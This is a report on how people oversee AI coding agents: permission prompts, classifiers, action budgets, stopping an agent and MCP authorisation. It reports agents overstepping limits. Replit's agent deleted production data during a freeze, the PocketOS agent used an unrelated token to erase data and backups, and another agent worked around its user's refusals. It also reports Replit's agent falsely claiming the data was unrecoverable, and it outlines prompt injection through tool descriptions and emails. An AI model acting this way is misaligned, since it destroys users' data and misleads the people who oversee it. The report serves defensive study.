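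Anthropic tested this by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research company, giving them coding work in a test environment, and replacing one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent), and 110 got past both the tester and the classifier. Testers blocked about 17 per cent early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

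Anthropic was measuring its own product, and it benefits when customers leave agents running for longer. The testers had less reason to be careful than programmers working on their own code. The commands were also "clearly dangerous", whereas the classifier is known to be weak on actions whose danger depends on what the user meant. Still, the test conditions alone probably don't explain a catch rate of 13.6 per cent, and they don't explain why testers did worse as the session went on.

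Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But a model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

An independent experiment gives a less one-sided result. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and making purchases. Seven went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved each action, a second relied on automated review, and a third set rules in advance. Yan's figures imply that the people who approved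 each action blocked roughly 60 per cent of the overreaching actions, about 6 percentage points more than automated review did. That gap is smaller than the uncertainty in the data, so the two methods worked about equally well.

These participants probably benefited from answering only 18 prompts, when a programmer may face hundreds, and from Yan's plain-language descriptions of each action. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited resource and compares two hypothetical safeguards for the same agent. The first asks the reviewer for approval five times, and she reads every request. With the second, a malicious action appears after about three hundred routine approvals, and she approves it without scrutiny.

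The wording of prompts matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files, and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking prompt to run "python3 setup.py" is approving whatever code that file contains.

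Chaturvedi and colleagues complain that the literature they reviewed invokes human oversight without stating who reviews, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule. With a Claude Code prompt, the user reviews the action and can refuse it, but often lacks the evidence to judge it. An organisation that relies on prompts to meet a legal duty of oversight should find out whether its reviewers catch anything. It could plant harmless test requests, as Anthropic did.

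### Looking away, or watching instead

Anthropic's data, reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, show that new Claude Code users let everything through automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among users with roughly 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from about 5 per cent of work steps for new users to around 9 per cent for experienced ones. The figures come from early 2026, when manual approval was still the default. Anthropic's study, reposted by The Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), cautions that part of the change may reflect users adjusting the settings to their preferences.

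Anthropic thinks experienced users have switched from approving each step to letting the agent work and intervening when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and it could be a better use of their attention. A programmer who sees the agent editing the wrong part of a project can redirect it without having approved fifty edits first.

However, interruptions would probably rise even if users paid no more attention. Someone who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing a prompt, but once the prompts are gone, interrupting is the only way to stop it. The interruption rate also doesn't show how many harmful actions users noticed, or whether they noticed in time. A user who is watching can correct a bad edit after it happens, but can do much less once the agent has sent confidential data to a public website.

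Salerno and colleagues found signs of both careful review and approval by default. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 21 per cent said they approved by default, and 34 per cent said they had become less careful over time. Yet 69 per cent said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, and 77 per cent said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. One interviewee with three hours to deliver some work said he would not read anything and would only test the result.

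These are self-reports, so actual attention may be lower. They suggest that the same person may supervise closely on one task and hardly at all on the next, depending on risk and time pressure. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. If a permission system learned from a tired user's approvals, it would learn to approve actions like those she had accepted without reading.

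### Small risks over a long run

Fatigue matters more as runs get longer. Suppose each step has a 0.1 per cent chance of a harmful action that nobody notices, and the steps are independent. The chance of at least one such action is about 5 per cent in a 50-step run and about 39 per cent in a 500-step run (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). To keep the risk of a 500-step run below 1 per cent, the chance per step would have to be no more than about 1 in 50,000.

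A harmful action goes unnoticed only if the agent attempts it and the check misses it. If the agent attempts one harmful action per 1,000 steps, a 500-step run with no check has the same 39 per cent risk of at least one unnoticed harmful action. A reviewer who catches 13.6 per cent of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did, reduces the risk only to 35 per cent. A classifier that catches 89 per cent reduces it to about 5 per cent, or to 8 per cent if it catches 83 per cent, the rate on the 52 real cases. The attempt rate is invented, but the comparison shows that habitual approval gives little protection.

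In practice the steps are not independent. If an agent misunderstands its task or follows a planted instruction, many later steps may also be harmful. If one run in a hundred goes wrong and contains 50 harmful actions, the average is still 0.1 per cent per step, but the chance that a given run contains any harm is 1 per cent instead of 39. The organisation would have fewer bad runs, but they would be much worse, so stopping a run early would prevent more damage than the simple calculation suggests.

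Reviewers also become less reliable during a run. By Anthropic's figures, they are less than a third as likely to catch a dangerous command after 50 prompts as near the start. A classifier isn't subject to fatigue, but its weaknesses are the same for all its users, so an attacker who finds one phrasing that it accepts may be able to use that phrasing against many organisations.

Some harm comes only from a combination of steps. An agent may be permitted to read a customer list and to post a file to a shared page, but together these steps publish the list. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. Even an attentive reviewer could approve both steps if each prompt showed only one of them. A per-step probability can't capture this risk, because whether the second action is harmful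 depends on what the agent did before.

### Permission for a class of actions

Auto mode pre-authorises Claude Code to read files and edit the current project. The survey by Salerno and colleagues suggests what limits programmers might accept on such permissions. In the survey, 98 per cent of respondents were more willing to grant read-only access, while 62 per cent would never grant access to sensitive data and 56 per cent would never grant administrator rights.

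It is harder to define a class that covers exactly what the organisation intends. The name of a command is a poor guide, as the broad Python rules show. Even a narrow command can have very different effects. The same command can send code to a company's private storage or to a public website, so auto mode now checks the destination before deciding.

Yan tried defining classes of action by their consequences. Participants in the third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. The rules should have settled most decisions in advance, but participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. They then approved most of the unrequested actions when prompted. Of the 148 that went ahead, 133 followed a human approval.

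The group with rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved each action (95 per cent confidence interval 8 to 32), and 14.5 points less than automated review. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they did not reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting them up. Pre-authorisation replaces review only if somebody is willing to commit to "allow" or "never". A deploying organisation may have to make that commitment, because individual users tend to put it off.

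Software also has to recognise which class an action belongs to. Yan built a program that uses a language model to classify tools by their descriptions, and tested it on 100 tools it had not seen, many of them deliberately ambiguous. Its labels matched those of human reviewers on the main type of action for 90 per cent of the tools, but on the complete set of action types for only 69 per cent. The program doesn't use the details of individual calls, so it would put a small purchase and a ruinous one in the same class.

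An agent can also stay within a class and still do something the user didn't want. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it also changed others. After another interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued by a different route, and he could not tell whether that route respected his refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let users distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach. For example, if a clinician refuses an agent access to a patient's psychiatric notes, the refusal should also cover a search that would return the same notes.

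### Action budgets and approval for consequential steps

An action budget, such as three orders per run, limits how much an agent can do within a permitted class of actions. Auto mode's limit of twenty refusals counts only blocked attempts, so an agent whose actions all pass the classifier never reaches it.

A budget on the number of steps reduces the risk of each run, but not of the whole job if the user starts more runs to finish it. With the earlier 0.1 per cent risk per step, a limit of 50 steps reduces the risk of a run from 39 to 5 per cent, but ten such runs bring the overall risk back to 39 per cent. A budget on consequences is more useful because it limits the damage even when the agent makes a mistake. If the agent and any agents it delegates to can delete at most 20 records in total, they can't empty the whole database because of a misunderstanding.

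When classes and budgets cover routine actions, the organisation can reserve approval for a few consequential steps, such as starting a new drug or paying a new supplier. Anthropic similarly recommends that users still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The prompt should show what will happen and to whom, and whether the organisation can undo it. A clinician can judge "start apixaban 5 mg twice daily for this patient" much better than they can judge the code that places the order.

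Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Users may reject a plan because they dislike its design, so the difference doesn't measure how well they spot danger. It does suggest that people engage more when they can see the purpose of the work and still change its direction. Approving a plan shouldn't replace approving the consequential steps, because the agent may depart from the plan or discover something that makes it unsafe.

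### One approval, several executions

Even a careful approval can fail if the system uses it more than once. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who approves a transfer of $500. The software issues a single-use token, which authorizes one transfer, and the payment goes through, but the confirmation never reaches the agent. The agent can't tell whether the payment succeeded, so it requests the same transfer again. The software correctly rejects the old token but then issues a new one based on the same approval, and the user pays $1,000.

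The same thing can happen when an agent delegates a task or resumes after a crash. Xu and colleagues gave three families of models 282 high-risk actions with uncertain outcomes, producing 10,152 runs. The agents proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8 per cent of runs. The rate was 58 per cent when a confirmation went missing, 46 per cent after a timeout and 24 per cent after delegation or a restart. The test situations were designed to cause confusion, so the rates would be much lower across all of an agent's work, but lost replies and timeouts are common in any large computer system.

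The remedy is to store how many times the user has authorised the action and how many times the system has carried it out. Xu and colleagues' system, CapLease, keeps a durable record linking the user's confirmation to the exact action, including its arguments and target. A new token or a request from another agent leads back to the same record. Before calling the tool, the system marks one authorised use as taken in a single operation, so two agents can't both claim it. If the user has approved one transfer, no uses remain for a second request.

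This limits how often the system starts the transfer, but after a lost confirmation it still has to find out whether the bank made the payment. Each call therefore carries a fixed key, and when the system retries with the same key, the bank's software returns the earlier result without paying again. If the receiving tool ignores the key, CapLease can't guarantee a single payment. With a tool that did recognise the key, Xu and colleagues found no duplicate effects in 12,000 tests that killed and restarted the process. An ordinary server ledger with the same records and rules worked just as well as CapLease, so the protection comes from the stored count rather than from a special kind of token.

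The system also has to recognise when two requests mean the same thing despite different wording or formatting. In a separate test, general rules failed to match 13.9 per cent of equivalent requests, and rules written for each tool reduced this to 0.9 per cent. None of this helps if the original approval was wrong or if someone has mislabelled a payment tool as read-only.

Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping approval identifiers and execution counts outside the model's prompt, because the harness may shorten or replay the prompt's history. This would prevent a timeout in the hospital's ordering system from turning one approved anticoagulant order into two. If a patient did receive a double dose, the board could check whether the clinician had approved a second order or the software had reused her first approval.

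## The Replit database deletion: limits, undoing and stopping

Counting how often a user has approved an action doesn't help when nobody approved it. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. Replit is a service on which people create and run software by describing what they want. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the app's production database, the live one rather than a test copy.

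Lemkin had declared a code freeze, during which nobody may change the live system, and SaaStr reports that he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. After some of its database queries returned nothing, the agent ran destructive commands anyway. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles, and Fortune (2025) gives matching figures. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data and called the deletion unacceptable.

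The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back because it had destroyed every version of the database. This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data himself. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that covered database changes. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on recovery, so it had little basis for any answer.

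### PocketOS: a deletion that reached the backups

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software manages bookings for car rental firms. The founder published his account the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. While working in staging, a test copy of the live system, it tried to fix a credential problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

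To do this, the agent used an API token, a string of characters that works like a password for software. It found the token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. One request erased the live database and the backups that Railway kept in the same volume. The whole episode took nine seconds. PocketOS had to restart from a three-month-old backup.

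Railway later recovered the database. Abdelwahab writes for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer has all its data again, and Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. The deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable to the customer, but Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible. By then, people had arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them.

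In both cases the agent had a legitimate task and no attacker was involved. The main difference is that Replit's agent already had access to the live data, whereas the PocketOS agent gained access by using a credential that somebody had left where it could find it.

### Written rules and enforced limits

Lemkin's code freeze was an instruction in the agent's prompt. Such an instruction makes a forbidden action less likely, but the model may still produce the command, and the harness will then run it. An enforced limit is a check in ordinary software that blocks the command whatever the model produces. An operator could enforce a freeze, for example, by switching the agent to a database account that can read records but not change them. SaaStr writes that Replit's design offered no way to enforce a true freeze.

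The PocketOS agent also had written rules. It later quoted one that prohibited destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a storage volume is at least as serious, but it isn't a git command. A person would probably have understood the rule's purpose and applied it here too. A limit on the token would not have depended on the agent understanding that purpose.

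Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, measured how often written rules are matched by an enforced control. The study covered 481 public CLAUDE.md files, in which developers give Claude Code standing instructions. Software picked out 4,661 passages with words such as "never" or "must", and a language model labeled 870 of them as security rules. The model then classified each rule by whether Claude Code had a built-in control for it. A control counted only if it covered the whole rule, including any conditions and who must approve the action.

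The model found a matching control for 16.6 per cent of the rules. Two security practitioners independently reviewed a sample of 180 passages, and the strict estimate based on their judgements was 4.4 per cent. A developer can enforce "do not run rails credentials" with a setting that blocks that command. No built-in setting can enforce "never commit secrets or tokens", because the controls recognise commands and file paths but can't tell whether a file contains a secret. The two rules look alike in writing, and the developer gets no warning that only the first is enforceable.

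These figures describe which controls exist, so they don't show how many projects were unprotected. A team could have enforced a rule with its own script, which Yan didn't count, or could have left a matching control switched off. The percentage also varies with the sample. In a second collection of files, the model found matches for 25.1 per cent of the rules. For rules about destructive commands, the share was 31.5 per cent in the first collection and 51.8 per cent in the second, though the model tended to accept matches that the human reviewers rejected.

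Written rules are still worth having. Yan cites earlier evidence that removing one sentence about the scope of a task raised an agent's rate of out-of-scope actions from zero to 17.1 per cent. But if a hospital shows its patient-safety board a prompt that forbids deletions, the board learns only what the hospital told the agent to do. The board should also ask which system would block a deletion if the agent attempted one.

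### Environments, credentials and backups

SaaStr admits it had not realised that Replit used one database for both development and production. Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate the development and production databases, and Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* described the change as a beta release. If Replit's agent had run the same commands on a separate development database, Lemkin would have lost only test data.

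The PocketOS case shows that separate environments aren't enough if one credential works in all of them. Crane complains that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one project or one environment, but concedes that Railway hadn't made this option obvious. His reply answers only part of the complaint, because most of the token types he lists limit where a token works but not what it can do there. A token for managing domains shouldn't be able to delete anything, even in the right environment. It also shouldn't be stored in a file that an agent can read while doing other work.

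Backups need the same protection. Many organisations keep them in case a disk fails, and a copy stored beside the original may be enough for some of those failures. But an agent with a powerful token can delete both at once. Organisations should check whether any credential the agent can reach could delete the backup, and somebody should have practised restoring from it. When their data was deleted, neither Lemkin nor Crane knew what he could recover.

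Railway's main fix was to extend its 48-hour deletion delay to requests from software. Customers who deleted a volume through its website already had 48 hours to change their minds, but requests from software took effect immediately. The delay would have saved PocketOS even though the token had excessive permissions and the agent guessed wrong, provided that someone noticed in time and the agent couldn't cancel the delay.

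### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

The value of such a delay depends on whether anyone can repair the harm afterwards. A reversible action can be undone, restoring the earlier state. A compensable action can't be undone, but a further action can make up for some or all of the harm. An irreversible action can't be adequately undone or compensated for.

| Kind of action | Example | Main control |
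| --- | --- | --- |
| Reversible | Deleting a volume that the host keeps for 48 hours | Checkpoints, backups and delayed deletion |
| Compensable | Paying a supplier twice and getting the second payment refunded | Spending limits and a record of each payment |
| Irreversible | Emailing a patient's psychiatric notes to a stranger | Holding the email until someone approves it |

The same action can belong in different rows depending on how it is carried out. Before Railway changed its system, deleting a volume through the website was reversible, but deleting one through the API was, as far as the customer could tell, irreversible. Reversible actions can also have irreversible consequences. Railway later recovered the database, but it couldn't undo the disruption to the rental firms that Saturday. Before the recovery, Crane spent a day helping these customers rebuild their bookings from payment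 records, calendars and confirmation emails, which is a form of compensation.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state to which a user can return. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes copies that include the project's files, the conversation with the agent and connected databases. By default, a rollback leaves the database unchanged. Users can choose to include the development database, but they have to restore the production database separately, to a chosen moment in the past. Caution is reasonable because returning a live database to an earlier state also removes every order customers have placed since. An organisation that relies on checkpoints needs to know exactly what each one restores. Rewinding the conversation alone doesn't restore a deleted file, and the agent's memory and internal state may also need resetting.

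Software can instead hold actions that reach outside the system, such as emails, in a queue. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's whole task as one transaction, as a bank's database does with a transfer. The agent changes files in a temporary copy, and its outgoing messages wait in an outbox. Before anything takes effect, the software checks the changes and messages together, along with the information they came from. If the task passes, it applies the changes and sends the messages. Otherwise it discards both.

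Checking the whole task can catch harm that comes only from a combination of steps, as when an agent summarises a log containing a secret key and then sends the summary to colleagues. Chen and colleagues tested 45 risky workflows, and without protection the agent completed a forbidden action in all of them. Stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14, while Cordon, which checks the whole task, stopped all 45. The researchers selected the workflows themselves, so this result is weak evidence of how Cordon would perform on unfamiliar ones, and the stand-ins may have been weaker than the products they represented.

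A queue also works only if every outgoing action passes through it. The PocketOS agent deleted the volume with a general-purpose command that sends web requests, so a queue that held only calls to a tool named "delete volume" would have missed it. After Cordon releases an email, it can't recall the message and can only keep the records that someone would need to compensate for any mistake.

### Stopping an agent

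Nobody could have stopped the PocketOS agent by hand within nine seconds. A stop button is more useful when an agent is partway through a long series of harmful actions, but pressing it may not end them all. Even after the model has finished its turn, a command it started may still be running, a sub-agent may be working on part of the task, and an approval request may be waiting on someone's screen.

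*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) sets out what a stop should guarantee. Once the harness accepts a stop, no new tool call or model request may start. The harness withdraws open approval requests so that a colleague can't restart the work by clicking "approve" later. It stops the sub-agents and ends the whole group of running processes, not just the one the user can see. It also has to check for a stop before every tool call, because checking only once per step can let another call through.

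Existing software often falls short of this. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used agent frameworks and found that none fully prevented actions from taking effect after a pause, cancellation or timeout. Tasks handed to other agents are even harder to stop. *Airlock* (2026) notes that A2A, a protocol through which agents pass work to each other, has no command for cancelling all tasks at once. An operator has to list the tasks and cancel them one by one, and even then the protocol doesn't guarantee success.

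Because of these gaps, the operator should also revoke the agent's credentials. Once the receiving system has registered the change, a process that survives the stop can't use them to make new requests. Revoking them is much easier if each agent has its own credentials. If PocketOS's domain software used the same token as the agent, revoking it would break that software too, and people hesitate to take down a working service.

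Revocation doesn't withdraw requests that another system has already accepted. The operator has to cancel scheduled deletions and queued payments in the systems that hold them, then check which actions took effect. *Agentao* (2026) describes a harness that helps with this check by recording a final event when each tool call finishes, fails or is cancelled. Without such events, an investigator may see that a payment began but not whether it went through.

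### Why the agent's explanation is not the incident record

Replit's agent called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part", and press reports repeated its statement that it had panicked. Crane also published his agent's answer as a confession. Neither text is good evidence of why the data was deleted, because an agent is very likely to apologize when an angry user asks why it destroyed his data, whatever the real cause. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had violated every principle it was given, although the rule it quoted covered only git commands.

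The agent's statements about the damage were no more dependable. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim instead of relying on it. If he had believed the data was gone, he might have given up on a recovery that worked. After any deletion, the organisation should check the database and the backup system for what still exists before anyone changes them further.

The incident record should come from software the agent doesn't control. Shah and Kathrotia argue that the harness must write its records to a store the agent can't alter, because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. In the PocketOS incident, Crane and Railway agree on the exact request that deleted the volume and the kind of token it used. A harness log could also show when the agent opened the file containing the token and what was in its prompt at the time.

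Even a complete record of this kind would not settle who has to answer for the deletion. The apologies obscure that question by placing the blame on something that can't bear consequences. A forum would do better to ask Replit why a development agent could change live data, and SaaStr why it put that data there without checking. In the PocketOS case, it would ask Crane about the stored token, Railway about the token's permissions and the immediate deletion, and Cursor about the safeguards it advertised.

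## The Model Context Protocol: whose authority an agent acts under

An agent deleted PocketOS's database using a token Crane had created. A valid token looks the same to the receiving system whether Crane or an agent sends it.

Many agents now reach other systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting language models to tools. MCP's rules help control which program can call which server. To establish who is accountable for a call, an investigator also needs to know which person the agent was working for and what that person had allowed it to do.

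### How MCP works

MCP divides the work between a client and a server. The client is part of the application that runs the model, such as an office assistant or a coding agent. The server is a program that offers a system's functions as tools, so a company could run one MCP server for its customer database and connect it to any assistant with an MCP client. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a September 2026 review by Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, cites a study that identified 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, dating from November 2024 to February 2026.

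In Model Context Protocol (2026), the client first asks the server for a list of its tools. The model reads a description of what each tool does. An attacker can plant instructions in these descriptions. The model selects a tool, and the client sends the server a call with the tool's name and arguments. The server carries out the call and returns the result.

A server can change its list of tools after an organisation has approved an agent that uses it. An agent approved when the server offered only calendar tools could later gain access to email without any change to its own code. Surapani and colleagues recommend reviewing an agent's permissions whenever its tools change.

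A sample search request in Model Context Protocol (2026) identifies the application making it ("my-app", version 1.0) but not the person using the application. The July 2026 version of MCP also dropped the session identifier that connected one request to the next, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). A server that needs to know who the user is therefore has to rely mainly on the access token.

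### Access tokens in the July 2026 rules

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the rules for the protocol's 28 July 2026 version. They build on OAuth, which lets one website use a person's account on another without learning the person's password.

Suppose Priya, an account manager, wants an assistant to read contracts in her company's customer database. The client's first request has no token, so the MCP server refuses it. The refusal contains the information the client needs to find the authorisation server, which issues tokens. It should also list the scopes (named permissions) the request needs. The client opens Priya's browser at the authorisation server, where she approves the permissions. The client then receives a code, exchanges it for an access token and includes the token in every later request.

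When the client requests a token, it must name the MCP server the token is for, and that server must reject tokens issued for any other server. If the authorisation server supports this binding, a malicious calendar server cannot use the token it receives to read the customer database.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server from passing on a client's token. If the MCP server has to call the database's interface to answer Priya's request, it needs a separate token from the database's authorisation server. According to Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025), passing tokens on could let clients bypass controls such as request limits and leave the MCP server unable to tell its clients apart.

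However, the ban doesn't require the second token to name Priya. The MCP server might use its own account for all users, in which case the database can identify only the MCP server as the caller. An organisation that wants Priya's name to reach the database has to arrange this separately. Surapani and colleagues mention one option, OAuth token exchange, which lets a service obtain a token to act on a user's behalf.

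Authorisation is also optional in MCP. A server that communicates with the client directly on the same computer should take its credentials from the local environment, often from settings stored on the machine. The rules wouldn't have protected PocketOS either. Binding stops a token from working at the wrong service, but the agent used Crane's Railway token at Railway.

Permissions can also build up during a task. When a client needs more permissions, it should request them along with those it requested before, so that it doesn't lose access it still needs. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, considers this a helpful clarification for long-running agents that need more privileges partway through a task. But an agent that needed to edit records for one step may keep that ability for every later step, until the token expires or someone revokes it.

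### Why access logs mislead

If Priya's agent exports the whole customer list because of an instruction planted in a contract, the database log may identify the wrong person. If the agent used her token, the log shows that Priya exported the list, and her employer might discipline her for something she knew nothing about. If the agent used a shared service account, which belongs to software, the log shows an account that may serve hundreds of employees and several agents. Giving the agent its own account is better, but the log still doesn't show whom the agent was working for.

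Surapani and colleagues call this the attribution gap. They consider these calls more dangerous than calls without a valid credential, because they pass every formal check and look legitimate. They cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, and Strata, a seller of identity software. Only 28 per cent of organisations in the survey could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems. The survey may not be representative, and Strata benefits from concern about the problem, but the figure is low enough that a deploying organisation should check its own systems.

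MCP now has standard names for trace identifiers, which are labels that accompany a request from one system to the next. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes how a trace can follow a tool call from the application through the MCP server to the systems behind it. An investigator could use the trace to match Priya's request to the export in the database log, but it wouldn't show that she had authorised the export.

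### The confused deputy

In EchoLeak, Copilot was a confused deputy because an outsider could use Copilot's access rights by sending an email. The confused deputy problem is older than language models, but an agent can also pass the outsider's request on to other agents.

Surapani and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance sub-agent, but not the read-only restriction. The sub-agent has a valid credential for payments, so the payment system accepts the call. It can check who is calling, but it can't detect that the request came from a stranger's email.

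MCP servers can become confused deputies even when the model has not been misled. A server that connects many clients to an outside service may present the same fixed identity for all of them. An attacker with a stolen authorisation code can exploit this to get a token without the user's consent. The protocol therefore requires such a server to get the user's consent for each newly registered client.

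Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection in general as a way for outsiders to use an agent's authority. They argue that its severity depends on how much authority the agent has at the time, not on how sophisticated the planted text is. This is a good reason to limit the agent's authority to what the current task requires.

### A delegation chain from a user to a customer database

An agent's effective authority should include a permission only if the user has it, the agent has it and the task's grant includes it. In set notation, this is U ∩ A ∩ T.

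Priya asks her agent to find customers whose contracts end this month, check whether they owe money, and draft renewal emails. For the customer database, the three sets are:

- U, Priya's rights: {read contacts, read contracts, edit contacts, export records}
- A, the agent's rights: {read contacts, read contracts, edit contacts, read payments, delete records}
- T, the task's grant: {read contacts, read contracts, read payments}

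The intersection is {read contacts, read contracts}. The agent can't read payments, although the task calls for it, because Priya can't read them herself. It can't edit contacts, although both of them have that right, because the task doesn't need it. The agent should tell Priya that it couldn't check the payments, and she can ask a colleague in accounts.

The agent then asks a sub-agent to find the contracts. The sub-agent's own rights are S = {read contracts, edit contacts, delete records}, and the agent grants it D = {read contracts}. Its effective authority is U ∩ A ∩ T ∩ S ∩ D = {read contracts}. Each intersection can only remove permissions, so this meets Surapani and colleagues' requirement that nobody in a delegation chain grants more authority than they received.

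What the sub-agent can actually do depends on the credential that the database receives.

| Credential | What the database allows | Whom the log shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The main agent's shared service account | Reading contacts, contracts and payments; editing contacts; deleting records | The service account |
| Priya's token | Reading contacts and contracts; editing contacts; exporting records | Priya |
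| A credential limited to the intersection | Reading contracts | Priya, the agent and the sub-agent, if the credential names them |

With the service account, text planted in a contract could lead the sub-agent to delete records, which Priya couldn't do herself. With her token, the sub-agent couldn't delete anything, but it could still export the customer list.

The intersection is easy to calculate once the three sets exist, but the task's grant is hard to define. Priya's rights are in a company directory and the agent's are in its configuration, whereas the grant starts as a sentence that a person or a model has to translate into permissions. If the agent's own model does this after reading a contract with planted text, the text could widen the grant. The system also has to recalculate the intersection during a long run, because Priya may change her instructions or lose some of her rights.

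### Signed delegation credentials

A delegation credential is a signed record of who gave which authority to which agent. In a 2025 proposal cited by Surapani and colleagues, South and colleagues argued that delegation to agents should be authenticated, authorised and auditable. They also want permissions written in ordinary language to be translated into access settings that people can review. Priya, for example, could look at a short list of permissions and notice if it included exporting records.

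The Human Delegation Provenance protocol, another proposal in the review, records the user's authorisation at the start of a session. Each agent in the chain then adds a signed entry about its own delegation. Anyone with the issuer's public key and the session identifier can verify the chain, even offline. Biscuit tokens also contain rules that software can evaluate, and an agent that passes on a token can add restrictions but can't remove any.

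If Priya's company used such a chain, it could show that she delegated the reading of contracts to the agent, which then delegated it to the sub-agent. The company still couldn't prove that she intended every later action, because her signature shows that someone with her key approved the task, but a model decided the steps. The chain doesn't prevent prompt injection either, although the database can reject calls that arrive without a valid chain.

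There is little evidence so far that these credentials work in practice. Surapani and colleagues rate tokens that combine an agent's identity with its delegated authority as between a concept and a prototype, and they found evidence only from single organisations. A chain across organisations is harder because the receiving system must also interpret the restrictions. A limit such as "contracts ending this month" is useless if the other company's database can't interpret it.

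### Where to check an agent's authority

Surapani and colleagues describe three ways to organise delegation. In agent-mediated delegation, the agent carries a token to the tool. This is simple but leaves the agent most exposed to becoming a confused deputy. In owner-mediated delegation, a person or an organisational policy approves an action when needed. In server-mediated delegation, the tool's server, or a gateway in front of it, checks both the user and the agent at the moment of access. This gives the most thorough control but requires agents, identity services and tool servers to support the same standards.

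They suggest choosing among these by risk. Priya's agent could carry a narrow token for looking up contacts, the server could check the agent's access to contracts, and Priya could approve the renewal emails before they go out.

Each check also needs a place to run. A check next to the model has access to the task and the conversation, but an agent may bypass it by reaching the tool another way, as PocketOS's agent did with a general-purpose web request. A check in the database is much harder to bypass, but the database may receive only a credential. Surapani and colleagues identify six possible places for a check, from the model's immediate surroundings to the target system, and recommend combining several. They base their recommendations on a structured review of 89 sources and present their requirements as a proposal open to criticism.

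They also list the information that a log needs for each call. Applied to the sub-agent's search for contracts, an entry would contain the following:

| Field | Entry for the search |
| --- | --- |
| Intent | Priya's request and the part that the agent gave to the sub-agent |
| Authorisation context | The people and agents in the chain, the permission to read contracts, its expiry time and the token's details |
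| Tool inputs | The search for contracts ending this month |
| Tool outputs | The contracts that the database returned |
| State of the delegation chain | The authority that each participant held at the time of the call |
| Policy decision | "Allowed", the rule that matched, and any risk score or human approval |
| Provenance links | Connections to the messages and earlier results that led to the search |

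An ordinary access log might contain only the search, the time and an account name. The additional fields would let an investigator see whether Priya asked for the search and whether another document influenced it. Surapani and colleagues note that provenance links take the most resources to record and search. NIST, the US standards institute, has identified the integrity of agents' audit trails as a gap. A complete log would also contain customer data, so the company would have to restrict who can read it.

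### Access to a tool and permission for a call

In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined whether software for building agents checks the values in a tool call before running it. The audit covered LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment services. All three let developers restrict which tools an agent can use, but by default none checked whether the values in a call were authorised.

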